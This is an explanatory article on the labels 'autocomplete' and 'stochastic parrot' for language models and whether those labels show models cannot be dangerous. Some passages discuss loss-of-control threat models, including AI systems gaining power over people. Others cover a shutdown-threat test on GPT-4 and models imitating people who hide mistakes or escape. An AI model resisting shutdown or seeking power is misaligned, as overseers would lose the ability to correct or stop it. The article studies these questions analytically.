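# "Autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" in debates over the risks of language models

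## What does it mean to call a language model autocomplete or a stochastic parrot?

"Autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" are informal names for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these programs on text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. People who call them autocomplete, or "fancy autocomplete", liken them to the word suggestions on a phone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings together language from its training text by probability, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, in the sense of probability theory.

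People use both names when arguing about whether language models are dangerous. Some hold that a program that only predicts the next word cannot scheme or escape human control. Others accept the description but deny that it rules out either. They disagree partly because "it predicts the next word" can refer to how a model produces its output, the task developers trained it on, or everything that goes on inside it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another.

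### Producing text one token at a time

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the software that cuts up text for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Given a passage, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

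Take the passage "She put the kettle on the", and suppose that only three words could follow. The scores are made up.

| Next word | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stove | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| table | 1.3 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| roof | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

The software that runs the model now draws one word at random in these proportions. If it draws "table", it adds the word to the passage and runs the model again on "She put the kettle on the table". This gives a new distribution, perhaps 0.5 for "and", 0.4 for a full stop and 0.1 for "beside". If the next draw gives "and", the probability of getting "table and" was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the text. On another run the first draw might well give "stove", and the model would then compute every later distribution from a different passage.

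Developers train such a model on next-token prediction. They run it on the opening of a passage that somebody has already written and compute a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the original sentence went on with "stove", the model above incurs a penalty of 0.51, and if it went on with "roof", 2.30. The penalty does not depend on whether the text was true, kind or useful. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, so that the penalty would be a little smaller next time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes several weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, a language model trained only on next-token prediction.

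### What the comparison with a phone gets right

Phone keyboards perform the same output step. Language models in Google's keyboard, Gboard, suggest the next word, offer to finish a phrase inline and re-rank candidate words when a finger lands imprecisely, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's next-word model, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a softmax at the end and a training penalty of the kind just worked through. The model has only 1.4 million parameters, and it predicted about one token in six correctly before any tuning to the individual user.

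The Google model had to be small. A phone keyboard should visibly respond to a key press within about 20 milliseconds, and its language model typically stays below ten megabytes, according to *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, some 125,000 times as many as the Google model. Phone keyboards have since started to use technology closer to that of the large models. In *iOS 17 makes iPhone more personal and intuitive* (2023), Apple announced that autocorrect would run on a transformer, the type of neural network used in most large language models. The programmer Jack Cook took Apple's predictive-text model apart and found what looked like a custom version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 34 million parameters and a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted. GPT-3 has about 5,000 times as many parameters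 as that model, so calling it "a larger version of the same thing" is close to literally correct.

With autocomplete on a phone, a person picks from the words the model suggests, while in a chatbot, software draws a word from the model's predictions and adds it to the text used to predict the next one. Repeatedly tapping the middle suggestion on a phone runs the same loop by hand.

The comparison leaves open how the model arrives at the probabilities. A table of how often each word follows "the" would yield a distribution over next words, and so would a program that kept track of the kitchen, the kettle and the person's intention to make tea. Both would produce a list of numbers that sum to 1, so an observer could not tell from the list's format alone which method had produced it.

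Researchers have found that models trained to predict text can develop internal representations that the word "autocomplete" does not suggest. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes a model that the researcher Alec Radford trained only to predict the next character of reviews. It came to track whether a review was angry or happy, since angry and happy reviews continue differently. More recently, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, they found that Claude represents the position in the line as a helix-like curve in six dimensions and in effect rotates such curves to compare them. Alexander argues more broadly that the task that shaped a system differs from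 what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, for example, but a person doing long division is not thinking about either.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* asks the reader to imagine a transcript in which a physics professor thinks about a student's question and then replies. It argues that a program would need some grasp of the physics to predict the reply well. This is plausible for very good prediction, but real models predict imperfectly, and a model can greatly reduce its penalty with shortcuts that involve no physics. The line-break result concerns only one narrow skill. Knowing that a model predicts tokens is therefore not enough to establish whether it contains a picture of the world, which requires examining the particular model.

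### From base model to agent

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Most people have never used a base model. The models they use have gone through post-training, which further trains a base model to follow instructions, produce responses that people approve of, or solve tasks.

The chat assistant came first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which is still next-token prediction, but on hand-picked text. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make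 outputs that the reward model scored highly more probable. The architecture stayed the same, and the three steps used only about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. Yet the contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The training also changed what the model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.6 for "stove" estimates how likely existing text is to continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, it partly reflects how the model has been trained to favour text that people reward.

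A reasoning model is a language model that developers train, using rewards, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The reward often depends on whether the result passes a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model first listed several candidates, including a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. It still produced all of this working by sampling tokens. Because each token becomes part of the passage from which the model computes the next one, the working can change the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that the steps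 are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, carrying out the actions the model writes and feeding back the results. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, the model might first produce tokens that spell a command to list the files. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, executes the command, adds the list to the passage and runs the model again. If the next tokens spell a command to delete a file, the scaffolding deletes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks of many steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". The model still ends in the same softmax as a base model, but software now acts on its output without a person in between.

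One product may contain all of this, so "ChatGPT is autocomplete" can refer to several things. The claim is true of the output step in the base model, the chat assistant, the reasoning model and the agent, but it describes the whole of training only for the base model. Alexander reports that some commenters find this difference minor, since they regard post-training as extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. They are right that post-training is added later, but it changes what the machine does by changing which outputs are probable.

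### Harms with and without an agent

Agentic risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing ends its operators did not intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The two overlap, but an agent that wipes a customer's records in pursuit of a badly specified goal causes agentic harm without causing a catastrophe. A chatbot could also contribute to a catastrophe without pursuing any goal of its own, by helping a murderous person make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind.

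The overlap between the two risks is usually called loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that people could not shut down for an afternoon would meet the European definition but probably not the report's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews accounts of how loss of control might happen. In one account, systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness could pursue some goals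 by gaining power over people. The word "autocomplete" seems to rule out the planning that this account depends on.

A language model can cause many harms without planning or having goals. For example, Bender and colleagues argue that internet text over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that models trained on it reproduce racist, sexist and other abusive language. Models also produce false information. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time, and their post-trained model did so 21% of the time. Training a model also uses energy, regardless of what the model writes. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

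Someone can call language models parrots and still consider them dangerous, because a system that only repeats patterns from its training text can still reproduce slurs and use energy. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the title of the 2021 paper, combines the two ideas. Writers on AI risk also don't always address the same harms. Bengio and colleagues restricted their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered.

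### Three uses of the same words

People use the phrases, first of all, to describe a mechanism. The linguist Emily Bender, first author of the 2021 paper, explains in her lecture slides that language models were once used to rank strings ("Which string is more plausible?") and that generative AI instead uses them to predict the next word ("What word comes next?"). Engineers who have no objection to the industry could give the same description. One can check whether it is accurate by looking at how the model runs and how its developers trained it.

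People also use the phrases to warn against reading a mind into text. Bender and colleagues write that the human tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" leads researchers and the public to take synthetic text as meaningful. This is mainly a claim about readers. Fluent sentences normally come from somebody who means something by them, so readers assume that synthetic text does too. The warning can be good advice even when a model is highly capable, since a correct answer about medicine is not evidence that the model cares about the patient.

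The remaining use of these terms is to dismiss a risk, by arguing that the model only predicts the next word and so cannot deceive anyone, want anything, or get out of control. This argument depends on the words "only" and "just". *against llm reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that comparisons with autocomplete are partly true but objects that they imply further claims without stating them, such as that a model has merely memorised its training text and cannot cope with anything new. Whether any such claim justifies dismissing the risk is a separate question from whether the description is accurate.

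Listeners can seldom tell from the wording alone which use a speaker has in mind. An engineer might say "It's just autocomplete" to explain why the same prompt gave two different answers. So might a parent whose child has begun to confide in a chatbot, or a legislator who sees no need for a safety law. The engineer and the parent can both be right even if the legislator is wrong.

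## Where did the phrases come from, and what did their authors claim?

The label "autocomplete" for language models grew out of products and press coverage rather than a paper. This happened in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 let people outside the laboratories type the start of a text and have the model continue it. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a paper whose authors took their account of meaning from an earlier paper about an octopus.

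### Autocomplete as a label for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Within months the software company Hugging Face had put up a website, Write With Transformer, that offered to "auto-complete your thoughts", and the programmer Jacob Jackson had built GPT-2 into TabNine, a tool that finishes lines of computer code. Neither meant the word as an insult, since both were offering autocomplete. In October 2019 John Seabrook's New Yorker article "The Next Word" discussed Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes people's sentences, and then GPT-2. When GPT-3 followed in 2020, The Verge called it "the ultimate autocomplete" in an article whose headline also called it astonishingly powerful.

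The word "autocomplete" suited GPT-2 and the first GPT-3. Both were base models, so anyone who wanted an answer had to write a text that would naturally continue with one. A user might type three questions with their answers, add a fourth question, and let the model write the fourth answer.

Mocking variants such as "glorified autocomplete", "autocomplete on steroids" and "spicy autocomplete" became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These phrases imply that the new systems are a more powerful version of the autocomplete on a phone keyboard.

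### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Researchers had quarrelled over this claim in a Twitter thread in 2018. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces the thread to a blog post and a response to it. Elizabeth Weil, who profiled Bender for New York magazine, writes that the two linguists wanted to illustrate what large language models can and cannot do.

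Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey to a listener. Understanding is working out the intent from the expression, as when someone hears "Open the window!" and realizes that the speaker wants a certain window open. They also require that the intent concern something outside language, in this case the window. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents, and they argue that nothing could learn how the two are paired from the expressions alone.

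The octopus thought experiment is meant to illustrate this. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands, where they find telegraphs and begin to exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

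O handles small talk well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how it went. O cannot build anything because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may still get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B has often answered that way and A will read meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, O gives itself away here because nothing it has overheard prepares it for this request.

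In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a comment on Weil's profile, the education writer Stephen Downes classes the octopus story as a version of the Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The stories are similar, but Searle's man passes every test and Searle still denies that he understands Chinese, whereas the octopus fails a test. Bender and Koller therefore took a risk that Searle did not, because a model trained on text might one day pass their test by giving good advice about the bear.

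Bender and Koller made a more definite prediction in an appendix. They had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals", looked at five of its completions, and concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". A pure LM, or language model, is one trained on text alone. The prediction had already failed by the time they presented the paper in July 2020, at a conference that gave it the prize for best theme paper. In May, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had introduced GPT-3. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

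Bender and Koller had offered the sum as a problem that requires relating language to something outside it, in this case arithmetic. A defender could say that GPT-3 produced the right string without knowing what eight is, but then the sum no longer tests for understanding. The patterns in text evidently reflect more of the structure of arithmetic than Bender and Koller had allowed for. This doesn't refute their definition, because someone can still think that understanding requires contact with actual windows and bears, however many sums a model gets right.

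Downes objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If human thinking takes place in a neural network, he argues, then it is stochastic too, and there is no special place in the head where meanings reside. The objection is fair against anyone who infers from the mechanism alone that a model cannot understand. It is weaker against Bender and Koller's narrower point about evidence, since a child who learns "coconut" usually learns from coconuts as well as sentences. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data tied language to something besides language. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students who read Bender and Koller's paper also engage with the natural counter-arguments.

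### Two earlier parrots

In May 2026, Bender published a Medium post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in which she named two people who had used the parrot metaphor before her. The philosopher Regina Rini wrote of a "statistical parrot" in July 2020, when philosophers were publishing their first reactions to GPT-3. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "randomized parrots" in September 2020.

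Russell is a poor precedent for using the phrase to settle arguments about catastrophe, because he warns of one himself. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that machines that pursue fixed objectives could resist being switched off, and that humanity could permanently lose control of them. A person can regard the language models of 2020 as parrots and still expect dangerous machines, whether from a different design or from later work on the same one.

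### What the 2021 paper warned about

The subtitle of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and Bender and colleagues answered mainly by describing the expense and harm of building large ones. They cited an estimate that an automated search for a better English-to-German translation model costs about $150,000 in computing for each 0.1-point gain in BLEU, a standard score for translations. They also asked who is harmed by the emissions. Their example was the residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100. These residents bore part of the environmental harm from ever larger English models, while nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

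Bender and colleagues objected that a large set of training data is not necessarily a varied one. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where some 67% of American users in 2016 were men, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Filtering the data could reduce its variety further. The developers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which excluded pornography but also pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

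Bender and colleagues also warned of wasted research. They argued that models did well on tests of language understanding by using accidental cues in the questions, so researchers who chased high scores might learn little about understanding.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes harms that follow when people mistake synthetic text for someone's words. McGuffie and Newhouse had prompted GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and the paper warns that extremists could fill a message board with such text to make potential recruits feel surrounded by people who agree with them. It also cites the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues warned of a separate risk that attackers can extract personal information from large models.

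The harm in all of these cases comes from people who deploy a model carelessly or maliciously, or from readers who misjudge what it wrote, and not from a model pursuing an end of its own. The paper's example of the "dangerous knowledge" that users might seek from a model is advice on avoiding tax. Its strongest warning, in the conclusion, is that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". Bender and colleagues do not say how extreme, and they go on to discuss harm to society and to different social groups. They do not predict that an AI system will escape human control, or argue that one couldn't. The omission is unsurprising, since GPT-3 had no tools and took no actions, but anyone who cites the paper against such a prediction has to supply the argument.

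### The dispute at Google

The paper became famous before it was published. Timnit Gebru, one of its two first authors, led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, another of the authors. Late in 2020, after the authors had submitted the paper to a conference, Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that if the company would not explain the request and discuss her concerns, she would plan to leave after a transition period. On 2 December she received an email accepting her resignation. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

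Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Google employees protested, and in February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell as well, saying that she had broken its rules by moving files out of its systems. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Slides from 2022 by Bender and colleagues name three more contributors who are not in the byline: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

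The stated disagreement was about energy, bias and Google's right to vet research. But for many readers, "stochastic parrot" became the phrase from the paper that Google had tried to stop. This gave a technical description a political association with researchers standing up to a company.

### The defining passage, clause by clause

Bender and colleagues define "stochastic parrot" in two steps a few sentences apart, first saying what a language model's text lacks and then saying what a language model is.

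According to the paper, a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and it rests neither on "any model of the world" nor on a picture of what the reader is thinking. Bender and colleagues say this is because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine is unable to share any. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who went through the passage sentence by sentence in a post of 4 October, notes the easy rebuttal that much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data contain the words of a letter, for example, but not the writer's wish to tell somebody something.

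He has most trouble with the point about the reader's state of mind. Companies use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, so in his view an industry adjusts the text to an imagined reader. He doubts that the model itself imagines anyone. A footnote in the paper covers a related case, in which a larger system steers a model's output towards a style or topic. Bender and colleagues say that such steering is not communicative intent, and their test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could pass that test by accepting legal liability without changing the model, so the test concerns who is responsible for the text rather than what the program computes.

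In the second step, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data. "Linguistic forms" is ambiguous. If the forms are single words or tokens, the statement is true of almost any English text, but if they are whole phrases, it implies a good deal of copying. "Haphazardly" fits badly with the next clause, where the model uses "probabilistic information about how they combine". Training adjusts billions of numbers to make the model predict text more accurately, so the model is not haphazard in any ordinary sense, although it may lack a purpose. The last clause, "without any reference to meaning", repeats Bender and Koller's conclusion, which the 2021 paper cites.

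### How the authors restated it in 2026

In March 2026 Mitchell published a Medium post titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies the phrase to language models and not to whole AI systems, which may combine a model with a search engine, a database or other software. The 2021 paper is consistent with this, since it nearly always refers to language models and uses "AI" only in passing. On "parroting", Mitchell writes that models are not designed for "verbatim playback of text" but reproduce smaller spans when these are probable continuations of what came before. This resolves the ambiguity in favour of short pieces, which makes the claim easier to defend and less striking. She adds that the phrase is meant as a warning against concluding that a program is intelligent because it is fluent, a mistake people make because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

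*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this last purpose as a new justification for the phrase. Its author accepts that people humanise AI too readily, but thinks the phrase was not originally about that. The 2021 paper gives Mitchell more support than the essay acknowledges, because the sentence just before the definition calls the reader's sense of a shared meaning an illusion.

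Bender's post in May goes further than Mitchell's. She calls "stochastic parrot" a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. She also rejects the word "just", which others put before the phrase but which is not in the original. In a separate text, Bender (2026) criticizes the term "artificial intelligence" as well, writing that it is hard to define because people keep reusing it for different things, and that a discussion without a working definition risks incoherence.

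Bender is right to reject "just", since the word turns a description into a reason to dismiss the risk, but she has used stronger language herself. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender (2024) said in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of twenty stock answers. The comparison is a sensible warning to check the answer, but it is wrong as a description, because the toy's answer has nothing to do with the question, whereas GPT-3's correct answer to "48 plus 76" depended on the question. A milder reading, that nothing in the model guarantees a true answer, would be correct.

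### Is "any model of the world" only a description?

The 2021 passage says that a language model's text does not rest on any model of the world, and it argues for this claim by giving a reason, introduced with "because". The claim could be false, so critics have looked for evidence that language models do have a model of the world.

In one of the clearest searches, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal in that position. The second result matters more because it shows that the output depended on the internal representation of the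 board.

This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce a model of something beyond the tokens. But it comes from a small program and a closed game in which the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a description of a bear determines very little about the bear.

Salvaggio would not accept Othello as a refutation in any case, because he reads the passage as a claim about what the text is grounded in, not about the model. He accepts that a language model has a model of its own world, a closed system built from the way people write, but says it lacks contact with the state of the world outside. If a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, it receives the answer as more text, and he doesn't think that this changes much at the level of meaning. His reading makes the sentence defensible, but it also means that a system can have an accurate internal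 picture, get fresh information through its tools and act on both, and still count as ungrounded, so calling a system ungrounded reveals little about what it can do.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* explains the confusion by separating at least seven claims that people make with the phrase. The crudest is that a language model is a Markov chain, a process that picks the next word from statistics about a fixed number of preceding words. The essay says that the 2021 definition describes such a process, and that the claim is dead. But a model that reads at most 2,048 tokens is still a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense, because it chooses the next token on the basis of those 2,048. It can't do this by looking the answer up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,048-token passages is 50,000^2048, which has more than 9,600 digits. No training text could contain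 more than a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to generalise to passages it hasn't seen. A commenter on the essay doubts that Bender and colleagues meant the crude version, since they describe big steps from older word-counting models to transformers.

Another claim on the list is that a model's apparent reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems. This can be tested, and the essay judges the claim to be weakening as models improve. A further claim is that a model cannot take part in giving reasons because nobody can hold it to account. No improvement in performance would refute this, but the essay says it does not show that a model cannot reason. A critic who loses on one claim can move to another without anyone noticing, and a defender of the industry can similarly pick the crudest version to refute.

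When the term "stochastic parrot" appeared in 2021, training models to follow instructions and please their users had barely begun. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that the term described models trained to predict text, and that fine-tuning them for specific tasks was then in its infancy. The second point is not quite right, because the 2021 paper's abstract already credits fine-tuning with record results on many tasks.

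### Into general use

The phrase spread well beyond people who had read the paper. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, jokingly applied it to himself and everyone else. Bender's page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage from Wired, Harvard Business School and the French newspaper La Croix, as well as a New Yorker sketchbook of November 2023, "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, is about the metaphor's influence on how people talk about education. By then the paper had more than 8,000 citations.

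Two essays in early 2023 presented similar ideas to the general public through other images. In "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", published in the New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared a language model to a compressed photograph, which keeps the outlines and fills in lost detail with guesses. He described a photocopier whose compression made it print the same area for three different rooms in a floor plan. The errors were dangerous because the wrong numbers looked sharp. Chiang also pointed out that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was right only about a tenth of the time with five-digit numbers, and concluded that it had not worked out the principles of addition. This is a better argument than "Three plus five equals" because it is based on how far the skill extends, but it too was a finding about one model.

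In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the philosopher Jeffrey Watumull published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in the New York Times. They called the program a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and complained mainly that it could describe and predict but not explain. Saying that an apple will fall if you open your hand is a prediction. To explain the fall, you also have to say why any such object would fall and what would happen if things were otherwise. Chomsky had held for decades that statistics cannot account for human language, and ChatGPT was a new example of the statistical approach he opposed.

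In January 2024, members of the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

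## Does the description show that a model cannot be dangerous?

A legislator who sees no need for a safety law because a chatbot is "just autocomplete" relies on an argument that people seldom state in full. It goes like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting text is all the model does.
3. Something that only predicts text has no goals and no understanding.
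4. Only a system with goals or understanding can pose an agentic or catastrophic risk.
5. So a language model cannot pose either risk.

Statements 2, 3 and 4 together imply the conclusion. Each premise has a reasonable defence, but the strongest defenders of some premises reject the conclusion.

### The training task

The claim about training is accurate for base models but incomplete for the products most people use. The Argument points out that next-token prediction is only one stage of those products' training. The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, but developers also train today's leading models on images and on signals such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the parrot metaphor therefore either excludes these models or is being applied beyond the paper's definition.

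One possible defence of the description is that post-training changes little. *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that fine-tuning mostly makes some of the characters a base model can already imitate more probable, rather than creating new ones. If that is right, "trained to predict the next token" is a fair summary of where a model's abilities come from. But this should not reassure the legislator, because any scheming character that appeared after post-training would already have been available in the base model.

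### What the trained program computes

The inference "so predicting text is all the model does" moves from a fact about training to a claim about the finished program. *Beyond Pattern Matching* examines this inference using a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that any information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register computes the total of the prices, perhaps by adding digits from the right and carrying, and it does this with wheels or circuits. Saying that it adds up prices does not tell anyone whether it carries digits or looks sums up in a table. Similarly, saying that a model predicts the next token does not specify the procedure it uses, and the program that kept track of an Othello board shows that the procedure can involve more than word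 statistics.

*No, really, it predicts next tokens* gives the best defence of the step from "it predicts tokens" to "it cannot be dangerous". The argument is that training adjusted every part of the model to improve its predictions, so any goal or skill inside it can affect the world only through the tokens it predicts. In the paper's example, a model knows it will be shut off forever unless its next token is "no", but the character it is writing would answer with the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". On this view, the model starts writing the lyrics and is shut off.

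A commenter tried a version of this on GPT-4, instructing it to answer everything with the lyrics and then threatening to shut it down unless it said "no". It said "no" about two thirds of the time. The result settles little, because a fan of the song might also give in to a threat, and the model may have treated the threat as a newer instruction. A theory that fits either answer is hard to refute, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the model will do next.

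The essay does not conclude that such a model is safe. It says, "If the predicted next tokens take over the world, it takes over the world", and grants that the characters can have goals. Acting only by predicting tokens does not limit what the tokens bring about, just as a general who sends every order by telegraph can still direct an army.

### A chess program that only predicts

Suppose somebody trains a program on millions of recorded chess games, only to predict the next move from the moves so far. Nobody rewards it for winning. The owner connects the program to a motorised board, which carries out whichever move it outputs, and plays against it.

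Midway through the game, the owner's king is stuck behind its own pawns and the program's rook has a clear path to the last row. Nearly everyone who has reached such a position has moved the rook there, because it is checkmate. The program gives that move a probability of, say, 0.95, the software picks it, and the motor slides the rook across. The owner has lost to a program that predicted what a player would do next.

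The outcome for the owner depends on how often the chess program predicts good moves, whether it still does so in positions that no recorded game contains, and whether the motor is plugged in. The owner would have lost whether or not the program wanted to win or knew what a king was.

The rule for picking a move also matters. Suppose that every position has one sound move, that 90% of the recorded players find it, and that the rest make various blunders. If the program has learned these proportions exactly and the software draws moves at random in those proportions, the chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the software always takes the most probable move instead, the program never blunders, although the people it learned from did so once every ten moves on average. The program is the same under both rules, and it only predicts moves. In a difficult position,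 however, most real players may make the same mistake, and the program would copy it.

The program also responds to resistance. If the owner attacks its queen, it will usually move or protect the queen, because people in the records did. The owner can best predict its moves by asking what somebody who wants to win would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the "intentional stance", and it works here whatever is going on inside the program.

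It is less clear whether such a system plans internally. One commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* argues that a system cannot find the best move in a chess position without something like search or planning in its internal computation. The commenter adds that AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's DeepMind, still plays better than 99% of people when its separate search procedure is switched off. This could be evidence of planning inside the network, but it could also mean that strong play needs less planning than people assume. The answer matters much less to an opponent who is already losing than to someone trying to work out where the program will fail, since a program that plans might cope better with strange positions than one that relies on familiar patterns.

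A chess program trained on records of games is harmless because it can only output chess moves. It can't stop its owner from unplugging it, and the games contain no examples of anyone resisting a shutdown. A language model's training text describes many people who hide their mistakes, hold on to power and escape from prison, and an agent's output can be commands to a computer. Whether a given model would imitate any of this behavior is an open question, and saying that it only predicts text doesn't settle it.

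### Understanding and ability

The claim that a text predictor understands nothing has serious support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a dispute among cognitive scientists. Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Goddu and colleagues reply that models don't know anything in the human sense. The review mostly sides with the sceptics but allows that some AI systems may be capable of a form of understanding.

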